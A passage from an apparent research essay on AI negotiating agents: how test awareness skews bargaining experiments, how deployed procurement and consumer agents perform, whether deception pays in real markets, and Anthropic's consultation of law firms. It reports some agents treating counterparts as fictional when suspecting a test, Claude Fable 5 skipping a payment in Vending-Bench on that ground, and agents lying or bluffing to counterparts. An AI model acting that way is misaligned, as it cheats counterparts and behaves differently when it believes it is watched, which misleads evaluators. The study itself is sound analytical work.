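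An agent may also care less about a counterpart it believes to be fictional. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that acted for different employees and had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing their tasks. Among the agents that suspected a test, 64% also treated the people, their world or the data as made up. In Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 justified skipping a payment on the similar grounds that its customers were simulated.

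For markets, then, the direction of the error is unknown, and it probably varies between models. The error affects estimates of earnings less than estimates of conduct. If suspicion makes an agent lie twice as often, the experiment will overstate how common lying is, but it can still show what each lie earned. The earnings become unreliable if the counterpart also suspects a test. A buyer that thinks it is playing a game may be more willing to tolerate insults or accept risky offers than if it were spending someone's money.

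More realistic simulations seem to reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use. The rates in handcrafted safety tests were much further off. Bargaining researchers could similarly base their markets on real customers' messages as well as real listings.

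### Evidence from agents in use

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but public claims about these systems describe their scale better than their results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports, citing Pactum's own website, that Walmart uses Pactum's agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. It also reports that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit handle procurement negotiations for large buyers, including Boeing and BP. These claims don't show whether a tougher agent would have saved the buyers more, or how the suppliers fared.

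Savings figures from a vendor would not settle this either. An average discount on completed contracts leaves out the suppliers that refused, and doesn't show whether those that agreed went on to deliver late or raise other prices. An independent study would need records of failed negotiations, a comparison group and data on what happened afterwards.

Agents that reach many agreements may do better on small supplier contracts, because a large company often can't afford to have its staff negotiate them. Suppose a company has 1,000 such contracts worth $20,000 each. A mild agent that wins a 2% discount from 80% of suppliers saves $320,000. A harsh one that wins 5% from 30% saves $300,000 and leaves 700 suppliers without an agreement. The harsh agent would do better with suppliers that depend on one large customer, because they would refuse less often.

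Consumers are beginning to use agents too. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, describes American agents that search their users' bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions and bargain with customer service departments for lower bills. Insurers and telecom companies that profited from passive customers now face agents that can keep negotiating without tiring. The "billions" in the headline are a possible cost to companies, not a measured saving. Much of the gain in these cases may come from asking for a discount at all, which requires neither lies nor threats.

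In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to settle. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations and introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law. This is weak evidence about agents, because the AI is advising the clients rather than negotiating for them, and attorneys may resent being second-guessed. But it is consistent with the experiments in which extreme demands prevented deals that would have benefited both sides.

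Of the cases with published data on both bargaining style and prices, Project Deal comes closest to a real market, but it involved 69 colleagues in one office.

### Memory, law and losses that nobody notices

Simulations may make aggression look more profitable than it is. In most of them, a cheated counterpart can't sue, warn others or take its business elsewhere next time. If a real company uses one agent for thousands of negotiations, the people it cheats may find out that they were all treated the same way. A lie that takes $5 from one customer is rarely worth a lawsuit, but the same lie told to 100,000 customers takes $500,000 and leaves a searchable record. The company could also lose customers whom the agent treated well, if they stop trusting anything it says. The small and inconsistent gains from deception in experiments might therefore become losses in markets where counterparts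 remember being cheated and can sue.

Simulations may instead make aggression look less profitable than it is, because real victims often don't know that they have lost anything. Agents in experiments usually know their exact limits and read every message, while a person selling an old lamp may not know what it is worth. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* emphasizes that people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not realize they were losing out. The forgotten subscriptions that Loupia describes also suggest that many people keep paying bills they would have cut if they had looked. Customers who don't notice a loss won't walk out, leave a bad rating or complain to a regulator.

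Both readings can be right, because they mostly concern different conduct. Courts and trading partners who remember past dealings punish what they can detect and prove, such as a false statement about a product, an insult or a price-fixing agreement. They do much less about a high opening price, slow concessions or a failure to mention that the buyer could have paid less. Real markets therefore probably reduce the rewards for lying and open hostility, but polite, truthful hard bargaining probably remains profitable. The main exception is a lie that nobody can check, such as a false claim about a rival offer or about the lowest price a seller will accept.

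Consumer agents could change this by making losses easier to notice. An agent that compares a quote with hundreds of others would reveal an excessive price that the consumer would have accepted.

### Anthropic's consultation of law firms

Developers have to decide how their agents should bargain before researchers settle these questions. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how agents should represent people in negotiations. According to Colliander's account, two people with knowledge of the company's thinking said Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic declined to comment.

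Anthropic has explored using a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is studying what norms models should follow when they negotiate with each other.

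The experiments offer some evidence on how often an agent should run checks and how suspicious it should be, but they don't settle either question. Frequent checks would catch bad deals, but they would also slow the agent down and could make it miss some good ones. More suspicion would have protected the buyers that believed false restaurant descriptions in Magentic Marketplace, but an agent that distrusts everything may also reject honest offers.

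The rules of existing professions are only a partial guide for AI agents. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, as Colliander notes, but that duty doesn't cover how to treat the person on the other side of the trade. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers are more specific about honesty. They forbid false statements of material fact to others, but ordinarily don't apply that ban to claims about the least a client would settle for. An agent that followed the same rule could not say that a broken lamp works, but it could say that its owner would never take less than $80 when the true minimum is $60. Off-the-shelf agents have gained little from such bluffs in experiments, so a developer could probably forbid bluffing at a small cost to its users. That estimate comes mainly from simulations, so a company that acts on it risks its customers' money.

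A developer's choice will also affect people who don't use its agents. Vaccaro, the lead author of the MIT study, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But she expects that differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.
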